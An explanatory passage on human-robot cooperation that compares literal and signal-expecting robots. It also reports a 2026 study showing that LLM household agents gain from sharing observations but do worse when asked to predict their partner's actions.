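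The robot that expects clear signals also does worse with people who aren't trying to be clear. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and those who want the tall one start with either block at random. The literal robot builds the tall shape for everyone and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects clear signals is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape choose their first block to be clear. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot is at least responsive, so a person can get either shape. This is an advantage when the same owner works with the robot every day and can learn from its mistakes.

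Emmons and colleagues address the objection by asking which results still hold when the user behaves naively. The result for the edited list of CUDA versions still holds, because a user who takes the list at face value picks a compatible version, but the result for the blank screen does not. Designers can use the same test to reject strategies that depend on a code nobody has explained to the user.

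### Sharing facts or guessing intentions

Many current household agents don't solve these games but ask a language model what to do next. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents gain from knowing about a partner. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of the same language model, did 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes. They couldn't talk to each other. In some settings, they could pool what they knew about objects, see what the other was doing, or both, but only when they were in the same room. In half the settings, each also had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own.

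The table gives results for the strongest and the weakest of the four models. The steps are for runs without prediction.

| What the agents share | DeepSeek V3.2: success | With prediction | Steps | Llama 8B: success | With prediction | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 60.9% | 55.0% | 4,214 |
| Knowledge of objects | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 54.3% | 56.2% | 4,914 |
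| Partner's current activity | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 58.8% | 56.6% | 4,022 |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 62.3% | 57.2% | 3,781 |

Sharing information mostly saved time and reduced duplicated work. DeepSeek's share of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1% when the agents could see each other's activity. Predicting the partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents acted on their predictions and left work undone because they assumed their partner was doing it. The predictions were also poor. When agents got no credit for naming an action already under way, the best one correctly predicted even the type of the next action only 35% of the time.

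Llama 8B did worst when it shared knowledge of objects but couldn't observe its partner's activity. The shared facts came with no indication of their source, and Szlatincsán and colleagues think the model couldn't infer that its partner had moved the objects. If so, labelling each fact with its source would be a simple fix, though they didn't test it.

Each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The instruction to predict also made the prompts longer, which may have hurt performance by itself, and stronger models might predict better. Most importantly, the "human" was another copy of the robot's language model. Two copies of one model should be unusually good at predicting each other, yet they still did better by watching.
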